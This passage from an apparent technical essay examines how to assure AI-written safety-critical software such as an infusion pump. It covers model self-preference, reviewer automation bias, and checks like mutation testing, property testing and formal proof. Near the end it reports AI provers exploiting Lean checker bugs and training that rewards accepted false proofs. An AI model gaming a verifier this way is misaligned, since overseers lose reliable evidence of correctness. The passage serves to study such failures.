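This seems to conflict with the results on contest problems, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures. The difference may come from the tasks, since choosing the same wrong option differs from failing the same test. It may also come from the models, since most of the twelve that Nogueira and colleagues tested were weak, and a strong model can look distinctive simply because it avoids their common mistakes. Neither result settles how independent two current leading models from different makers are, which is the case that matters most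 for a safety-critical tool.

A related problem is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own work more highly than other judges do. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found it in GPT-4 and Llama 2 when the models compared summaries of news articles. The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and when the researchers trained them to do this better, their self-preference grew. The models tested are now obsolete, and judging a summary is more a matter of taste than checking a dose limit.

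Removing the author's name from a file would probably not remove this bias, because the model can still respond to the style. Using a different model is the more obvious remedy, but Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that a similar model will have a milder form of the same bias. Self-preference is a separate problem from shared blind spots. It can make a reviewer too lenient about a fault it notices, whereas a shared blind spot can keep even a severe reviewer from noticing the fault. Strict scoring rules could help with leniency but would do little about blind spots.

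None of these experiments tested whether one model can find a misread safety requirement in another model's work. Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting the same misreadings in the code, tests and hazard analyses of several devices, giving them to pairs of models to review, and counting how often both models missed each one. The result would directly estimate the covariance, and developers could use it to choose the pair.

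### Measurable help without independence

The 48 programs from the repeated interceptor experiment support two readings, and both are correct.

On the hopeful reading, suppose a developer has one of the 18 programs that appear to share the circle fault and picks a second program at random from the other 47. There is a 64% chance that the second program does not have the fault. If it doesn't, the two will disagree on about one input in 2,400, and a few thousand random inputs would probably expose the disagreement without anyone working out a right answer. Now suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a program and all the remaining doubt is about faults of this kind. If a long comparison with a second program finds no disagreement, the assessor's confidence rises to about 96%. That gain is much larger than the one or two points from the author's own tests on hard faults.

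On the cautious reading, the assessor must not multiply two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both fail. If 18 of the 48 programs share the fault, a pair chosen at random fails together on about 57 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, the pair would fail together on about 0.1 in a million, so multiplying the rates would understate the risk of joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

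The AI results fit well with what Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* after reviewing the research on human programmers. They saw clear evidence that diversity increases reliability, but no agreement about how much, and they considered the assumption of independence untenable.

How much this matters depends on the reliability target. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which acts only when something has already gone wrong, had a software target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator accepted one in 1,000. A measured gain from diversity could help support a claim at that level. For a target of one failure in a billion, the assessor would have to know how rarely the versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,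 argue that no experiment can establish this. Even a test of a million inputs is about a thousand times too short to show one coincident failure in a billion. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it, and one such argument is that two companies trained their models separately.

### A vote cannot check the specification

All the programs in these experiments came from a specification that the researchers treated as correct. Ron and colleagues counted a program as failing when it disagreed with a reference program built from the same specification. If the specification had contained a wrong condition, the 27 programs with no failures would have reproduced the error.

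If five models each implemented the thrust-reverser requirement from the runway accident in a different language, without coding faults, a vote among the five versions would still keep the reversers locked on the wet runway. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, $\theta$ is 1 on that input, so adding versions would not prevent the failure.

Separate programs can be more useful when a specification is unclear than when it is wrong, but a vote may hide the disagreement that would expose the problem. For example, if three models each write software for the infusion pump, two of them might adopt the clock-hour rule. When a patient who had 4 mg at 13:55 asks for another 4 mg at 14:00, the correct program refuses, but the other two outvote it. The pump gives the overdose, and a log that records only the final decision doesn't show that the programs disagreed.

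During development, the same disagreement would be valuable. If one program refused a dose that two others allowed, an engineer would have to ask what the specification means by "an hour", and could check with the hospital before any patient used the pump. Ron and colleagues suggest studying how common failures could help find ambiguous specifications automatically. To find these ambiguities, the engineer should record every disagreement and not let a majority vote settle it. The Swedish railway did something similar in operation by stopping the trains when there was a disagreement.

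Checking the specification itself requires independent work before programming begins. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers independently prepared two specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically, so they could find and repair faults before anyone wrote the programs. Another project used three specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote them all, and Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only". A developer repeats this arrangement by asking one model to restate a requirement in three formats and then giving each version to a different model to program.

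## What happens when people review an AI's hazard analysis

A safety engineer may have knowledge that an AI model lacks, for example from years of watching nurses use infusion pumps. The engineer could use that knowledge to find a misreading repeated in every artifact the AI wrote, but only by looking for hazards that the AI left out.

Suppose an AI system drafts 40 entries for the pump's hazard analysis and an engineer reviews them. The engineer reads "counter fails to reset on the hour", agrees that this is a hazard, and moves on. The engineer is done with this task after 40 checks, but the search for hazards the AI missed has no clear end. If that search finds nothing, the document looks the same whether the engineer spent two days searching or two minutes. The engineer's signature shows that a named person accepts responsibility for the analysis, but not that anyone looked for hazards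 beyond the AI's list.

### Siddique's model

In March 2026, Umair Siddique proposed a mathematical model of this problem in *The Competence Shadow*. The model includes four effects of an AI's draft on its reviewer, each with a value for how much of the reviewer's ability remains.

| Effect | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Framing ($\alpha$) | Hazards outside the AI's categories become harder to think of | 0.8 |
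| Attention ($\beta$) | 70% of the effort goes into checking the AI's entries | 0.3 |
| Confidence ($\eta$) | Reviewers drop some of their own findings because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure ($\gamma$) | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique illustrates framing with a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might organise its analysis around mechanical failures and collisions. A reviewer working through those categories could easily miss how a person with dementia might respond to the robot.

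Let $q_h$ be the share of hazards that an analyst would find alone, and $q_{AI}$ the share that the AI finds. If one person reviews the AI's draft, the share in the final analysis is

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\,\alpha\beta\eta\gamma\,q_h.$$

The reviewer keeps everything the AI found and adds some of what it missed. Siddique uses 0.85 for the analyst and 0.65 for the AI. The four values multiply to about 0.1, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of the usual ability to find missing hazards, and

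$$Q = 0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.1008 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68.$$

The analyst would have found 0.85 without any help.

These values are illustrative, and Siddique says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. If all four were set to 1, the same analyst and AI would find $0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.85$, or about 0.95, so the assumed effects account for the whole drop from 0.95 to 0.68.

Even much weaker effects could cancel the benefit of the AI, provided that all four occur and their values multiply. In this example, AI-first review does worse than the analyst alone whenever the product of the four values is less than about 0.67, and four values of 0.9 give 0.66.

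The attention value is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that a reviewer with 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards. People tend to find the obvious hazards first. If each hour of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards, and the same pattern applies to the time that managers cut, the result rises from 0.68 to about 0.71, which is still well below 0.85.

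### Other ways to divide the work

Siddique compares AI-first review with three alternatives. If people and the AI work separately and then merge their lists, they find 0.88 of the hazards. If a person does the analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find 0.90. If the AI does only paperwork, such as formatting and cross-referencing, the figure is 0.84.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.88 is calculated for three human analysts and the 0.68 for only one. The same formulas give the other figures in this table.

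| Arrangement | One analyst | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and people review | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Separate analyses, merged afterwards | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| A person goes first and the AI looks for gaps | 0.90 | No formula given |

Separate work still leads AI-first review by about 15 points, but whether it beats human-first work is much less clear. The 0.84 for separate work must be too low, since adding the AI's list to the analyst's own cannot reduce the 0.85 that the analyst had already found. It is too low because only this formula includes a penalty for blind spots that everyone shares. Without the penalty, one analyst and the AI would find about 0.95. The human-first figure of 0.90 leaves out time pressure, although Siddique's description of that arrangement includes it. With the mild time pressure that Siddique suggests for separate analyses, it would fall to about 0.81.

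Siddique also makes a slip in the threshold offered as a rule for safety teams, which is the AI quality at which AI-first review would match an unaided analyst. The paper gives it as 0.74, but its formula gives 0.84, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the analyst.

The model is a reasonable argument for letting people do their own analysis before they see the AI's list, but its figures are too uncertain to put in a safety case.

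### Code reviewers who start from an AI's list

The model is based on two biases known from psychology, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to a first estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers doing hazard analysis. The closest existing test is probably a code review experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems, mostly with structure and documentation, in small programs. Then 29 professional developers did 72 reviews, some alone and some starting from a review by GPT-4, a model that is now very old.

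GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had found the usual 50% of the problems that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%. The actual result implies that they found only about 14% of those problems.

This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median and assumes that the problems GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the rest. Still, it is much closer to Siddique's assumption (17%, before time pressure) than to no effect. The sample was also small, and the statistical model that Tufano and colleagues fitted is consistent with GPT-4's help having either halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem.

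The developers still did some searching themselves. They added about five points to GPT-4's list, compared with about eight in a review without GPT-4. But they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had already commented on, and they saved no time.

In a third set of reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted problem and told them an AI had written it. The developers usually kept the whole list. People can evidently confirm good entries, so a complete draft would be very useful, but a reviewer cannot tell from a draft whether it is complete. Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI's review only after a person has inspected the code.

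More recent work suggests that reviewers do scrutinise AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that reviewers took more care with the AI-written code or that it had more problems.

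In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was complex, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found. Spending longer on existing code would also do little to reveal a missing function.

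The evidence on time pressure is mostly opinion. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners describe code arriving many times faster while the number of reviewers stays the same. This fits Siddique's account of shrinking schedules, but *3100 Opinions* did not measure review times or count missed faults.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Medicine has more experiments with experts. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's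 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the experts' judgements before and after they saw the AI's advice. Pathologists judged whether a measurement was above or below a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, and in 29 others they corrected a mistake after good advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the errors worse. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

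An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, which was always right on the first ten. When it was later wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. People could come to trust a hazard-analysis tool in the same way, by using it on familiar equipment before anyone uses it on a new design.

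*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and many of the positive results came from paid online workers with little reason to be careful. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale.

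None of these results separates wrong entries from missing ones, a distinction that matters a great deal in a hazard analysis. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues that does separate them. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the omissions. This is evidence against human reviewers being especially blind to omissions, but the physicians missed most of both. The paper did find that AI judges were especially weak at catching omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested fixed this.

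The effort needed to make corrections may also affect how people review a hazard analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A reviewer can approve an entry in a hazard analysis with one click, but adding a hazard means writing a constraint, finding a test for it and perhaps reopening the design.

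### Who should go first

The most direct trial of whether people should see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own gives some support to seeing it first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one order or the other.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then the AI | 82% |
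| AI first, then the physician | 85% |

Both groups clearly gained from the AI, and the three-point gap between them could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

This is consistent with Siddique's model. The AI scored 87% by itself (90% in the abstract), higher than the unaided physicians, and in the model, AI-first review also works better when the AI is that much stronger. For hazard analysis, a company would first have to show that its AI finds more hazards than its engineers do, which is difficult without a complete list of hazards to check both against.

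Having the person work first also has a weakness, because the AI can anchor on that person's answers. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's "independent" list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

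Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models saw a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis, they included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5's drop was smaller when it reasoned for longer. A list that contained the right diagnosis helped every model, though partly because the model could repeat it.

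An engineer can easily avoid most of this by giving the AI only the description of the system and saving its answer before showing it the engineer's own list. The engineer and the AI can then look for gaps in each other's work.

People accept useful challenges from an AI, though not always for good reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of research papers, and several said the AI had made valid points that human reviewers had missed. One expert accepted three criticisms with the same comment: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." Some leniency seems sensible in a hazard analysis, because people can die if a reviewer rejects a real hazard, whereas accepting a doubtful one usually just costs money.

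The STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues is meant to provide the same benefit within AI-first review. After each step, it prompts the engineer to add items and lists areas where it may have missed hazards. This is better than asking for a signature, but the engineer has already read the AI's list by then, and the suggested areas may narrow the search again. The tool could prompt the engineer for hazards before showing its own.

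### What the assessor needs on record

An assessor reading the finished document can find a wrong figure, a constraint that doesn't match its hazard, or the absence of a hazard they already know about, but can't tell how hard anyone searched for hazards. Siddique gives the example of two failure-mode tables that look identical. An AI formatted an engineer's own reasoning in one, while an engineer accepted AI-written entries without looking further in the other.

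Siddique suggests that assessors ask which arrangement produced each part of the analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where the entries came from. The second question has no good answer yet, because what counts as good enough depends on values nobody has measured. A project can answer the other two if it keeps records from the start.

| Record | What the assessor can judge from it |
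|---|---|
| The analyst's own list, saved before anyone opened the AI's | What a person found without the AI's influence |
| The AI's unedited output, with its version, prompt and system description | What the AI had to work from, and whether it had seen the analyst's list |
| The source of each final entry (person, AI or both) | How much of the analysis rests on the AI alone |
| Rejected entries, with names and reasons | Whether reviewers dropped findings because the AI lacked them |
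| Hours spent checking entries and hours spent searching | Whether anyone had time to look for missing hazards |

Two lists made separately also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in the same way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the analyst lists 40 hazards, the AI lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

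$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

The merged list contains 46 hazards, so about four are probably missing from both. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, so an assessor should treat four as a minimum. The estimate also requires both lists to describe hazards at the same level of detail. If the AI had seen the analyst's list and repeated 28 of its entries, the estimated total would be about 43 and the merged list would contain 42, so the copying would make the analysis look almost complete.

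A project that uses AI-first review can test its reviewers. Before the review, a colleague removes ten known hazards from the AI's draft. Afterwards, the colleague counts how many the reviewer restored and puts the rest back. If the reviewer restored only two, the assessor has good reason to doubt that the review found many of the hazards the AI itself missed, since those are probably harder to find.

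Researchers don't yet know which records help reviewers most. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code contributions, lists the value of provenance traces, validation logs and written rationales as an open question. The experiment by Khojah and colleagues gives slight evidence that reviewers use such material when they have it, because 14 of the 32 practitioners consulted the prompt displayed with the code, either as a requirement to check against or as background.

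A dated list of hazards can also mislead, because the analyst may have asked a chatbot for ideas before writing it. An assessor who suspects this can ask the analyst which hazards they considered and ruled out, and why. Someone who did the analysis themselves should be able to answer in some detail, including about hazards they left out of the document.

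## Technical checks that do not depend on the author

Human review depends on memory, time and patience. Some technical checks depend on these much less, because the expected answer comes from a source that the program's author can't influence. Each check still relies on something it doesn't verify, and if the AI system that wrote the program also supplies that part, it can contain the same misreading as the program.

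| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Faults it catches | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the requirement | The requirement, and a tester who has not seen the code | Failing tests | Slips, and misreadings that the tester doesn't share | The requirement and the tester's reading of it |
| Mutation testing | The code, its tests and small planted faults | The share of planted faults that the tests notice | Gaps in the tests | That the original code is right |
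| Properties | A rule for every input, and a program that generates inputs | An input that breaks the rule | Faults on inputs nobody thought of | The rule and the range of inputs |
| Reference data or measurement | Known answers, or readings from an instrument | Differences from the tool's output | Wrong formulas, wrong units, hardware effects | The reference, the instrument and the choice of what to measure |
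| Recorded trials | The finished tool, realistic conditions and a pass mark | A count of successes and failures | Problems that arise in use | That the trial resembles real use |
| Formal proof | The code, a formal specification and a proof | Acceptance or rejection | Any departure from the specification | The specification, the checker and the model of the machine |

### Existing tests and planted faults

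The simplest of these checks is a test by someone who has not seen the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, fresh AI sessions came close to meeting this condition but still missed about 75% of the hard faults, so a tester needs knowledge as well as independence from the code.

Tests that predate an AI's work are independent in the same way. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a plagiarism detector that crashed for one user. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it and submitted a long, confident explanation. The crash disappeared, but so did the tool's output, and the existing unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of file names that differed only in capital letters. Claude's misunderstanding of the problem could not affect tests that already existed.

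Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, either the tests have a gap or the change did not affect the program's behaviour.

Suppose the tool raises the limit in the clock-hour pump from 4 mg to 5 mg. A test that gives 4 mg at 13:10 and requires the pump to refuse another 4 mg at 13:30 still passes, because the total of 8 mg exceeds both limits. The engineer learns that the suite needs a test with a smaller second dose.

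Suppose the tool deletes the line that resets the counter on the hour. The AI's own test, which requires a dose at 14:00, fails on this copy, and the tool counts that as a success. The tool would also count a success if its change corrected the pump, because the same test would fail again. A suite of tests that enforce faults could therefore get a perfect score. Mutation testing shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the code, which is useful only if the tests' expected results are right.

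### Properties that must hold for every input

In property testing, someone writes a rule that the program must always obey, and a tool tries thousands of random inputs, looking for one that breaks it. For the pump, the obvious rule is the dose limit, but an AI that misread the limit would write the wrong rule here too.

Rules that don't mention the limit are more promising. A patient's body doesn't respond differently to a drug because a new clock hour has begun, so moving every dose request 10 minutes earlier or later should not change the pump's decisions. The clock-hour pump breaks this rule. It allows a second 4 mg dose when the requests come at 13:55 and 14:00, but refuses it when they come at 13:45 and 13:50.

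Suppose a tool picks a random gap of less than an hour between two 4 mg requests and tries the pair at two random times of day. If the gap is a fraction $p$ of an hour, the pair crosses an hour boundary with probability $p$. The pump gives different answers when only one of the two attempts crosses a boundary, which has an average probability of

$$\int_0^1 2p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Ten such comparisons would miss the fault less than 2% of the time, without anyone having to know the limit. But someone has to think of the rule, and an AI that assumes clock hours are correct probably won't. A list of general rules for dosing devices, written before the AI starts work, would avoid that problem.

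### Measurements and trials

An engineer can also compare a program with something outside it, such as published data or an older program that does the same job. Trail of Bits gave three leading models of late 2025 a one-line C function that adds 1 to a whole number and asked for a Python version. All three wrote the same code, and none mentioned that the two languages behave differently when 1 is added to the largest number C can hold. Python returns a larger number, while C leaves the result undefined. Comparing the two programs on ordinary inputs would show no difference. They might disagree on the largest number, but the engineer would still have to find out what the original developer intended.

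The engineer could run the pump into a beaker on a scale and record the weight every minute. The record would show 8 mg in five minutes regardless of the value in the software's counter. It would also reveal a motor that delivers 10% too much, which a test of the software alone would miss. But the scale measures only how much the pump delivered, so an engineer who thought doses should be counted by clock hour could still add up the readings from 13:00 to 14:00 and approve them.

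A trial puts the finished tool into realistic use, where it may fail for reasons nobody listed. The trial needs a pass mark set in advance and a record of every attempt. A tool that fails half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five attempts, so a report of a single success is weak evidence if the developer can leave out the failures.

Trials can support only modest claims about reliability. To be 95% confident that a tool fails less often than once in $n$ demands, an assessor needs about $3n$ demands without a failure. A target of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 demands, which is feasible for many tools, but a target of one in a billion requires about three billion.

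### Proofs that nobody has to read

A formal proof covers every input. Someone first writes a specification in a mathematical language, usually with a precondition (what the program may assume about its inputs) and a postcondition (what must be true of its result). A prover, which may be a person, a conventional program or an AI system, then looks for a chain of logical steps that shows the code meets the specification.

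Finding a formal proof can be very hard, but checking one is simple, because a program only has to confirm that every step follows one of a few fixed rules. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a program from a source it doesn't trust.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of the memory.
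2. The sender writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The receiver's computer works out, from the program itself, the exact statement that the proof must establish.
4. A small checker on the receiver's computer goes through the proof step by step.
5. If the proof establishes the statement, the computer runs the program.

If someone alters the program in transit, the third step will generally produce a different statement, and the original proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program obeys the policy too. The receiver has to trust the policy, the software that produces the statement, and the checker, but can ignore the sender's reputation.

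*Keel* (2026) applies the idea to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs small programs supplied by users. Keel's developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker, a proof that the checker is sound, and proofs about its C code. An AI system helped produce both a safety tool and the evidence for it. Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker, checked every proof, so the reasoning isn't circular. The developers still had to make sure that the theorem Lean checked was the one they needed.

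Proofs can now be far too long for people to read. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped prove a theorem about a small operating system. The system's kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a still longer proof, at about 17 million lines of Lean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and declared "full confidence".

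### Proving the wrong rule

If the pump's AI writes a specification that limits the drug to 4 mg per clock hour, a prover can show that the code meets it for every possible schedule of doses. The checker will correctly accept the proof, but the safety claim still relies on the AI's own judgment because the AI wrote the specification.

A proof that the tool meets the AI's own specification can rule out every implementation error, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the AI misunderstood the requirements. A perfect suite of the AI's own tests would have the same limitation.

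However, a proof greatly reduces how much people have to read. An assessor who trusts the checker can ignore the code and concentrate on the specification, which may be only a few lines long. If a pharmacist and an engineer have separately written another version of the dose limit, a solver can search for a schedule that satisfies one version and breaks the other. Given the clock-hour rule and the true rule, it would soon find a pair of doses such as those at 13:55 and 14:00.

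Verification tools help much less without a second version. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that these tools are designed to show that code meets a specification, and have limited ability to assess whether the specification captures what people intended.

### Specifications written by AI systems

An AI may write a program without a specification to check it against. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method of generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of short exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a specification.

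The model followed the example in the prompt, which came from the earlier method and had no postcondition. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can write specifications, but it shows that "verified" can mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues also note that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.

A specification may also be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. Their system requires every proof to refer to the specification, yet 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one collection of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into another language or from the tests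 themselves.

Even working programs often had poor specifications. In the second collection, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, about 41%, also passed further checks, which included running the postcondition to test whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

People also write weak specifications. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. The researchers inspected a sample of translated specifications and found that a handful had trivial solutions. Some of these had lost conditions when an AI translated them, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

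Planted faults can reveal a weak specification, just as they reveal weak tests. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap capital and small letters. The verifier accepted an empty specification, and also one that covered only small letters and didn't say which capital each should become. The researchers altered the function in various ways and scored each specification on how well it rejected the altered versions. The exact specification scored 0.94, the weak one 0.36 and the empty one 0.09. The empty one scored above zero only because the verifier had failed to complete an unrelated part of one proof. This method has the same limitation as mutation testing, since an exact statement of the clock-hour rule would also score well.

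The worst case is a specification that describes the fault as correct behaviour. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three models 1,403 short, human-written C programs from programming contests, each with its written requirement. Of these programs, 903 were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell the models which ones. Each model had to write a specification that a verifier could check against the program.

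A model wrote a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The verifier accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 attempts. The researchers used an automatic method to classify these cases, attributing 111 to specifications that followed the faulty behaviour and the other 74 to specifications that were too weak. The classification agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the split is approximate.

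The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much a successful verification should raise an assessor's confidence. The last column shows the result of Bayes' rule for an assessor who starts at 90% confidence.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 94.8% |
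| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 98.4% |

The result for GPT-5.5 is encouraging, but even with that model, three quarters of the correct programs did not get a pass. The misunderstandings behind the wrong programs were also not its own. A model that misreads a requirement when writing a program may well misread it again when writing the specification. The models may do better with extended reasoning, which Wang and colleagues switched off.

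A specification that copies the code is also easier to prove. One program used a short formula to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it put the same formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it was also given the requirement, which described building the pattern step by step, it wrote a specification that followed those steps, and the verifier could not complete the proof even though the program was correct.

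Among the correct programs, the verifier accepted 22.7% of specifications written from the code alone and 18.5% of those written from the code and the requirement. A developer who keeps revising a specification until it verifies may therefore end up with one that repeats the code. Wang and colleagues tried a procedure that first asked the model what the requirement implied, and later allowed an AI judge to keep a specification that failed verification. The procedure raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29.5%.

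### Faults outside the proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a good trial of what proof can achieve. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression library in Lean and proved properties of it, including that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blog's author removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and asked it to look for faults. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times with unusual inputs.

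Testing found no memory faults in the library's own code, which is an impressive result. It found one in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of the library that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. Two functions that returned the file unchanged would satisfy the theorem about decompression, so that theorem leaves much about the compression method unproven. The project's other proofs cover more of the method, and comparing the library's output with files from an established program would test whether other software can read it.

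Proof checkers have faults too. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that a checker only raises the question of who checks the checker. Its main evidence comes from Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs.

According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, in July 2026. The disproof worked only because of a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have that bug, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

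A second checker clearly helps, but as with separately written programs, its failures may not be independent of the first checker's. Hindustan Times says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, which is a reasonable expectation. However, in August 2026 Lean reported a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda had accepted. The same notes list two other false proofs that nanoda caught and a memory fault that didn't affect it.

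The software around the kernel matters too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that appears with Lean's check marks because of a fault in a text-handling function.

Many of these false proofs came from people or AI agents who were looking for weaknesses, but an AI prover can also exploit a bug without being asked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in Lean. Training that rewards a prover for every proof the software accepts will also reward any false proofs it accepts.

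A proof checker can be faulty, so its approval isn't a guarantee. But a faulty checker is much easier to manage than a faulty specification. Many people use the same checker, and once someone repairs it, they can rerun all the old proofs. A specification with a misread dose limit may exist in only one product, and a repaired checker will still accept the proof.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's second one

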